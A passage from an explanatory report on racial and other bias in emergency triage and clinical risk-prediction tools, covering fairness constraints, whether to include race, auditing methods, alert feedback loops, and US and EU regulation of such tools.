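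A constraint can also make a tool less fair if the training target is biased. In the earlier example of nurses who gave one of two equally ill groups fewer urgent levels, a model that couldn't tell the groups apart closed the gap. Calibrating by group would restore the gap, because the model would have to match each group's recorded rates. Lett and colleagues calibrated their models to physicians' admission decisions, so if physicians admitted too few Black patients, a better-calibrated model would reproduce that bias more closely.

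The wider evidence on such methods is thin. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, nearly all of which reported that their correction reduced bias. All 35 used past records, and none tested the corrected model in clinical use. The review covers work up to November 2022, so it misses the more recent experiments.

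### Tuning to the local hospital

Local tuning can help a disadvantaged group without using race, if many of its members attend a hospital where the tool works badly. In the two Houston county departments, where most patients were Hispanic or Black, Ostermayer and colleagues counted 5,433 visits with sepsis. At the threshold Epic recommended, 3,180 of them, or 59%, never produced an alert. A threshold chosen from the hospitals' own data would have caught more of the sepsis visits, but with more false alarms.

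Tuning does less to close gaps between patient groups within a hospital. A tuned model learns from the hospital's records, so if clinicians there take fewer cultures from Black patients, it learns that pattern too. It also learns mostly from the majority group. At Oregon Health & Science, Black patients made up 5% of encounters, compared with 66% at Emory, so errors that affect only Black patients would have little influence on the tuned model in Oregon.

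### The case for removing race

Until recently, many medical formulas explicitly used race. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a standard equation for estimating kidney function raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. In 2021, two professional organizations helped develop an equation without race. Twelve Philadelphia-area health systems later dropped race from four algorithms. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the kidney equation changed.

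A growing number of specialties and institutions are removing race from their clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) reports that a race-free method for estimating heart-disease risk became standard in March 2026. Adoption is uneven, for example with the kidney equation (McGovern, *From Equation to Equity*, 2026). Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues (2025), in *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity*, found 42 risk calculators that use race or ethnicity.

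Critics argue that these adjustments treat a social category as a biological one and encourage clinicians to do the same. Race is also a crude category. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* argues against building a separate model for each group because many people belong to more than one. Triage developers have mostly avoided the issue by leaving race out of their tools, as in TriageGO and KATE.

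A developer needs to know the race of past patients to retrain a model under a racial fairness constraint, even if the finished model never uses race. Medicare stopped collecting some race and ethnicity data in July 2025. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports that, without those data, the death-rate ratings of thousands of dialysis centers could improve or worsen with no change in care.

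### The case for including it

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue that a model may need race when other inputs are less reliable for one group. Their example is family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors record less reliably for Black patients. They studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of them enrolled at community health centers. Black participants developed the cancer more often than White participants, but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%).

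A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for White participants and not at all for Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it underestimates the risk of Black patients with no recorded family history. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight on family history differ by race, Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, compared with 69.1% of the whole sample. The AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, so a developer looking at overall accuracy would hardly have noticed a change that moved many people across the screening cutoff.

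In triage, too, an empty problem list is less informative for a patient who rarely sees a doctor, and an oximeter reading of 93% is less reassuring in a patient with dark skin. A model given patients' race could learn to discount both. But if it is trained on nurses' triage levels, it could also learn that nurses rate Black patients as less urgent, and copy that bias directly instead of through proxies. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustment may not help when the training target is biased. Including race is therefore most useful when the inputs are faulty and the target is sound, and most dangerous when the reverse is true. A triage model trained on nurses' scores may have both faulty inputs and a biased target.

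A hospital could try to measure the underlying problem directly, using skin tone for the oximeter and the number of past visits for the problem list. Measuring skin tone avoids treating a light-skinned and a dark-skinned Black patient alike. But direct measures may not be enough. A diabetes model remained miscalibrated by race even with ten further inputs, including income, insurance and family history (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*).

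### Judging a tool by its decisions

Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) treats race as one more fact that may help predict illness. On this view, a predictor doesn't have to cause the illness, and race would become irrelevant if doctors knew enough about a patient's genes and surroundings. Manski accepts that some patients are offended by the use of race, but knows of no research showing how many.

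The diabetes study takes the same decision-theoretic approach, which judges a model by the expected results of the decisions it leads to, but finds less benefit from including race. In survey data on about 18,000 adults, Asian Americans with a predicted diabetes risk of 1% had a real risk of about 2%, and adding race to the model corrected the error. But screening is worthwhile only above a risk of about 1.5%, and adding race left most people on the same side of that threshold, including 84% of Asian and 97% of Black participants. Those who crossed it were close to the threshold, where screening makes little difference. Assuming a screening costs $100, the average gain from adding race was about $1.50 a person, and nearly nothing for Black and Hispanic people. The researchers conclude that other concerns, such as patients' trust, could outweigh a benefit that small.

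They warn that this may not hold when resources are scarce. If the country could screen only the riskiest half of adults, the cut-off would rise to about 6%, and including race would benefit minority groups about ten times as much. An emergency department is closer to this case. Most patients at level 3 would gain from being seen sooner, but the department can't see them all first, so an error in ranking makes someone who would have gained from earlier care wait longer.

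*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. It recommends collecting urine by catheter when the risk exceeds 2%. The first version used race, which the 2022 version replaced with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. The change made sensitivity significantly more equal between Black children and others, but it had almost no effect on expected outcomes, which scored 0.9504 before and 0.9499 after on a scale built from the costs of care. Anderson and colleagues conclude that making a model's predictions fairer does not necessarily make its results fairer.

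The evidence for that last step is shaky. The gap in expected outcomes between Black children and others fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068. Anderson and colleagues call the change statistically insignificant, but it is three times its reported standard deviation, which would normally make it significant.

The averages also do not show a large change in which children were recommended for a catheter. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained a recommendation and 35 lost one. The calculation counts both unnecessary catheters and untreated infections as harms, so the total can stay the same even when different children are harmed.

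## What an audit can and cannot see, and who must do one

A hospital can correct a biased tool only after someone has found the bias. Some researchers think bias is easier to find in software than in nurses' judgment, because software leaves records and can be rerun on the same case.

### Why software might be easier to check

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that unfair decisions are easier to investigate when an algorithm makes them. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, also worked on the cost and heart-attack studies. The reasons for a person's unfair decision are hard to establish, because people hide their motives and often don't know them. An investigator also can't have a nurse repeat a past triage decision with only the patient's sex changed. But a developer has to choose a training target, a set of inputs and a body of past cases,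 and an investigator can examine each choice and run the finished model on altered cases as often as necessary. The argument depends on the law requiring developers to keep records of these choices and open them to investigators.

The cost algorithm is good evidence for this view. Obermeyer and colleagues traced its bias to the training target and worked with the manufacturer on a new target that removed most of the bias. No hospital could diagnose and change its nurses' habits so precisely. Software is also much easier to test. The French researchers needed 1,563 clinicians to test responses to one invented patient, while Young and Matthews tested each of five language models on 9,346 pairs of cases.

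Rerunning the cost algorithm with patients' race changed would not have revealed its bias, because the algorithm did not use race. Comparing its scores with a separate measure of illness, the number of chronic conditions, exposed the bias. Emergency departments often have no such measure, and without one, even a complete record of the software's behavior may not show bias.

### What an auditor may not see

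A hospital can measure how well a vendor's model performs even if the vendor keeps the code secret, because it needs only the model's scores and its own records. The University of Michigan team did this for Epic's first sepsis model and found that it performed badly. But to explain a gap or fix it, a hospital has to know the model's inputs and training target. An auditor who saw lower scores in one group could not have guessed that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis unless someone disclosed it.

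Overrides are a bigger problem, because the software's record ends when the nurse takes over. In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests the software had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release. Prior approval is slower and better documented than triage, where a nurse can override a recommendation in a second without recording a reason.

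Many audits cannot reliably compare groups because some groups have too few patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a hospital or practice review its model whenever sensitivity differs between groups by more than five percentage points. A gap of that size is worth worrying about, but the rule is hard to apply to small groups. Oregon Health & Science recorded 53 Black patients with sepsis in about 17 months. With that few patients, an alert with a true sensitivity of 60% for both Black and White patients would break the five-point limit by chance nearly half the time. Measuring the gap to within five points would take about 380 Black patients with sepsis, or roughly ten years of data.

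Hospitals could solve this by pooling their results. In the four-system study of Epic's model, Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each site and combined the findings, so no patient data left any of the health systems. A vendor with hundreds of client hospitals could organize a much larger study of this kind. But the pooled figure would describe the average hospital and could miss a gap that exists only in one state, such as Oregon.

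Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a tool gives 900 patients in a group a 4% risk of critical illness and another 100 a 30% risk. It predicts 66 cases, and 66 patients do become critically ill, so its average prediction for the group is exactly right. But 26 of the cases came from the 900 and 40 from the 100. If the alert threshold is 35%, none of the 100 patients triggers an alert, although 40% of them become critically ill. An auditor would catch this by comparing predicted and actual risk in each range of scores, especially around the threshold. Errors for Black women and Black men can also cancel out when the two are combined, and Alamoudi and colleagues found that studies almost never examine combinations of characteristics such as race and sex.

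### When an alert changes its own evidence

Once a hospital switches on an alert, the alert influences the records used to judge it. An alert prompts a nurse to ask for a blood culture, the culture leads to a diagnosis of sepsis, and the diagnosis counts as a success for the alert. When developers next train the model, they use this patient as an example of sepsis, and a septic patient who had no alert and no culture as an example of a patient without it.

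The earlier example of an audit that found no gap shows how much this can matter. In that example, 100 patients in each of two groups had sepsis, and the alert ran silently. The table adds two ways staff might respond after the alert goes live. The alert stays the same in every case, with a true sensitivity of 56% in Group A and 48% in Group B.

| | Recorded cases, A | Recorded cases, B | Sensitivity in the audit, A | Sensitivity in the audit, B |
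|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert runs silently | 90 | 70 | 54 of 90 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| Staff test and diagnose every septic patient it flags | 92 | 76 | 56 of 92 (61%) | 48 of 76 (63%) |
| Staff also miss a quarter of the unflagged cases they used to find | 83 | 69 | 56 of 83 (67%) | 48 of 69 (70%) |

In the second row, the alert brings eight missed patients to clinicians' attention, six of them in Group B, and the records become a little more complete. But the audit results now wrongly show that the alert works slightly better for Group B. In the third row, clinicians have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. They find fewer cases than before the alert existed, yet its measured sensitivity is the highest of the three rows.

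Steady sepsis rates after a new alert is introduced, like those Wong and colleagues reported, don't rule out this kind of feedback, because the two effects can cancel. If staff in the example missed an eighth of the unflagged cases instead of a quarter, they would record 160 cases in total, the same number as with no alert.

Feedback can also run the other way, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm if treatment prevents the predicted outcome. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two hospital systems. They assumed that clinicians acted on a model's predictions of death and saved some of the patients, then retrained the model on the resulting records. With sensitivity held at 90%, the model's specificity (the share of well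 patients it correctly leaves unflagged) fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining, depending on the assumptions.

The simulation did not compare patient groups. But if staff act on alerts more readily for one group, the next model will underestimate that group's risk, just as it would if nurses had prioritized that group more often.

### Silent running and withheld alerts

The simplest safeguard is to run a tool silently before launch, as the Boston-area hospitals did with Epic's version 2. This provides a clean baseline, but the baseline becomes outdated as staff, patients and equipment change.

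Hospitals can also keep a silent model running beside a live one. At all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, version 1 kept calculating scores in the background after version 2 took over the alerts. This lets researchers compare two models on the same patients, but the comparison probably favors the live one a little. Patients whom only version 2 flagged were more likely to get a culture and be recorded as cases, which then counted as misses for version 1.

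A more informative method is to withhold a few alerts at random. The software still calculates and stores every score, but staff see nothing for, say, one alert in 20. If they order cultures for 60% of patients whose alerts they saw and 40% of those whose alerts were withheld, the alert is changing their behavior for about one flagged patient in five. A hospital could calculate this separately for each group to see whether staff respond to the same alert differently for different patients. Even with 100 alerts withheld in a group, the margin of error is about ten points, and withholding 100 at a rate of one in 20 takes 2,000 alerts in that group.

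A withheld alert might have saved a life. A hospital could withhold alerts only for patients who scored just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would still need ethics review. Or it could withhold nothing and compare those patients with the ones just below the threshold, who are nearly as ill but triggered no alert. Both options reveal little about the sickest patients.

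Monitoring has to continue for as long as the tool is in use. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend regular calibration checks, performance figures by group, incident reports, logs of each decision and a record of which software version was running. Their recommendations concern general practice, but the version record matters just as much in triage. If a hospital retunes the model in March and changes the threshold in June, its annual figures combine results from three versions of the tool.

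### What an adequate audit contains

An audit that could detect the problems described so far would need five things.

1. **Every arrival.** The data should include patients who left before a clinician saw them, with the first vital signs, the device that took them, the complaint, the arrival time and the version of the software.
2. **Groups and their sizes.** Race, ethnicity, sex, age, main language and insurance are the minimum, with combinations of them where there are enough ill patients. Each figure needs a margin of error, so that nobody mistakes 15 patients for a finding.
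3. **More than one reference standard.** Clinicians can judge the correct triage level from the arrival record without seeing the patient's race, the tool's advice or what happened later. Deaths within 30 days provide a check that depends less on anyone's opinion, and testing a random sample of patients whom nobody suspected of illness would reveal cases missing from the records.
4. **Staff response.** The nurse's level before seeing the advice, the advice, and the final level all have to be on file.
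5. **Outcomes before and after.** The audit should follow waiting times, time to treatment, return visits and deaths in each group.

For the last of these, Alamoudi and colleagues suggest controlled interrupted time series and cluster-randomized trials. A controlled interrupted time series tracks an outcome month by month before and after the tool is introduced and compares the trend with that of similar departments that did not adopt it. The Yale evaluation of TriageGO had no such departments, so its researchers could not separate the tool's effect from seasonal changes. A cluster-randomized trial randomly assigns departments or shifts to get the tool or not.

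The auditor also has to choose a definition of fairness. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones. Equal opportunity requires a tool to have the same sensitivity in each group. Equalized odds also requires the same false-positive rate. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. That would be a poor standard for triage, since a group with more elderly patients ought to have more urgent cases. Reporting only sensitivity is not enough either, because a tool that flagged every patient would have perfect sensitivity in every group.

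None of this requires new statistics. The main demands are clinicians' time to review charts and extra seconds at the triage desk, both of which are scarcest in crowded hospitals.

### What hospitals check now

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that made the hospital's records system. Among those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. So about 29% of all US hospitals were using a predictive model they had tested for bias, and 36% were using one they had not.

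The survey relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that had only looked briefly at AUROCs by race could count that as a check for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins or in larger systems were more likely to evaluate their models. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals are therefore more likely to depend on tools that nobody has checked locally.

The 2023 figures predate the federal duties described below, and practice may have improved since. But Wong and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that health systems still commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients.

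Researchers who build models have set hospitals a poor example. Rountree and colleagues reviewed 45 widely cited articles on models that predict heart disease or severe covid-19, and none reported a fairness metric. Some compared AUROCs between men and women or between racial groups, a method with the same limits as Wong and colleagues' audit of Epic's model. Of the 14 heart-disease articles with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from a single group. The review covered only two diseases and stopped in 2023, so its findings may not apply to triage research, but Alamoudi and colleagues also found that studies in general practice rarely report errors by group.

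### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, and nearly every hospital does. A 2024 rule applies it to "patient care decision support tools". The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services explained the rule to hospitals in a letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). The rule's definition of these tools includes ones that are not automated, so it appears to cover the Emergency Severity Index as well as TriageGO. The office lists pulse oximeters among its examples.

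Since July 2024 the rule has barred hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources. The office suggests auditing the tools in real use and letting staff override and report suspect decisions, but it requires neither, so a hospital can comply without doing an audit like the one above.

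The duty to look for risk is also poorly suited to triage because it applies only to tools that use a protected trait as an input. The office suggests testing whether the output changes with that trait. The cost algorithm left race out, so it would have passed this test for race, as would a triage model that learned nurses' biases from neighborhood and insurance. TriageGO and KATE use age, so the duty covers them, but a hospital that tested only how their output changes with age would learn nothing about racial bias. The general ban on discrimination still covers such tools, but it cannot help anyone until someone discovers the problem.

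The rule is still in force, except for its provisions on gender identity, which a federal court in Mississippi struck down in October 2025. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest stands. Enforcement is less certain. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Under that law, it now pursues only intentional discrimination and treats statistical gaps as one kind of evidence of intent. The change took effect immediately, without the usual public comment period, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people.

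The July change did not amend the rule on decision support tools. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that Section 1557 now also covers only intentional discrimination. Almost none of the mechanisms that bias a triage tool involve intent. Nobody chose a cost target, or an oximeter that reads high on dark skin, in order to harm Black patients. The record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues value could still matter, because a developer who keeps the same target after seeing an audit has made a knowing choice. That also gives a cautious hospital lawyer a reason to advise against auditing at all.

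The same shift makes racial thresholds riskier to adopt. The Office for Civil Rights wrote in 2025 that using race as an input may attract more scrutiny than using age. Its current director, speaking about the Title VI change, said the department would not push hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Outside monitoring has also weakened. KFF's *Elimination of Federal Diversity Initiatives* describes cuts to federal staff, funding and data collection devoted to health disparities.

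### What vendors must disclose

Since January 2025, federally certified health records software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended population, its training data, how developers validated it and its known risks. Developers have also had to manage those risks. Both requirements end on December 28, 2026, under *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification program.

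Nonalgorithmic summarizes the office's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened these disclosures while treating patients, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The first is probably true, but a description of training data is useful to a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool, even if a nurse has no use for it in the middle of a shift. The third is weaker, because the Office for Civil Rights tells hospitals to meet their duties under the nondiscrimination rule partly by asking vendors what their tools use as inputs. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts. Large systems will probably get it, but small ones have less bargaining power.

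The FDA does not review every tool either. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance that interprets the exemption more generously. For example, the agency generally does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. Software that recommends one triage level might benefit, though it is debatable whether a nurse with two minutes per patient can review how a model weighed dozens of inputs. There is less guidance for language models. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in August the agency published a nonbinding discussion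 paper on generative AI in patient care and asked for comments.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, so a developer can't avoid the law's main duties merely by arguing that a nurse makes the final decision. An amendment postponed the start of those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

From then on, the developer will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, test the system's accuracy, build in automatic logging and monitor the system after sale. If the system keeps learning in use, the Act also requires its developer to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works, and public hospitals must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights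 before they first use it.

The Act goes well beyond US law, which leaves almost all of the work, and the choice of method, to the hospital. But the Act sets no limit on how large a gap between groups may be, and it doesn't require anyone to compare the tool's advice with the nurse's first judgment. Hospitals must keep logs for at least six months, but one that deletes them then would lose its evidence on a small group of patients long before it had enough cases to measure a gap.
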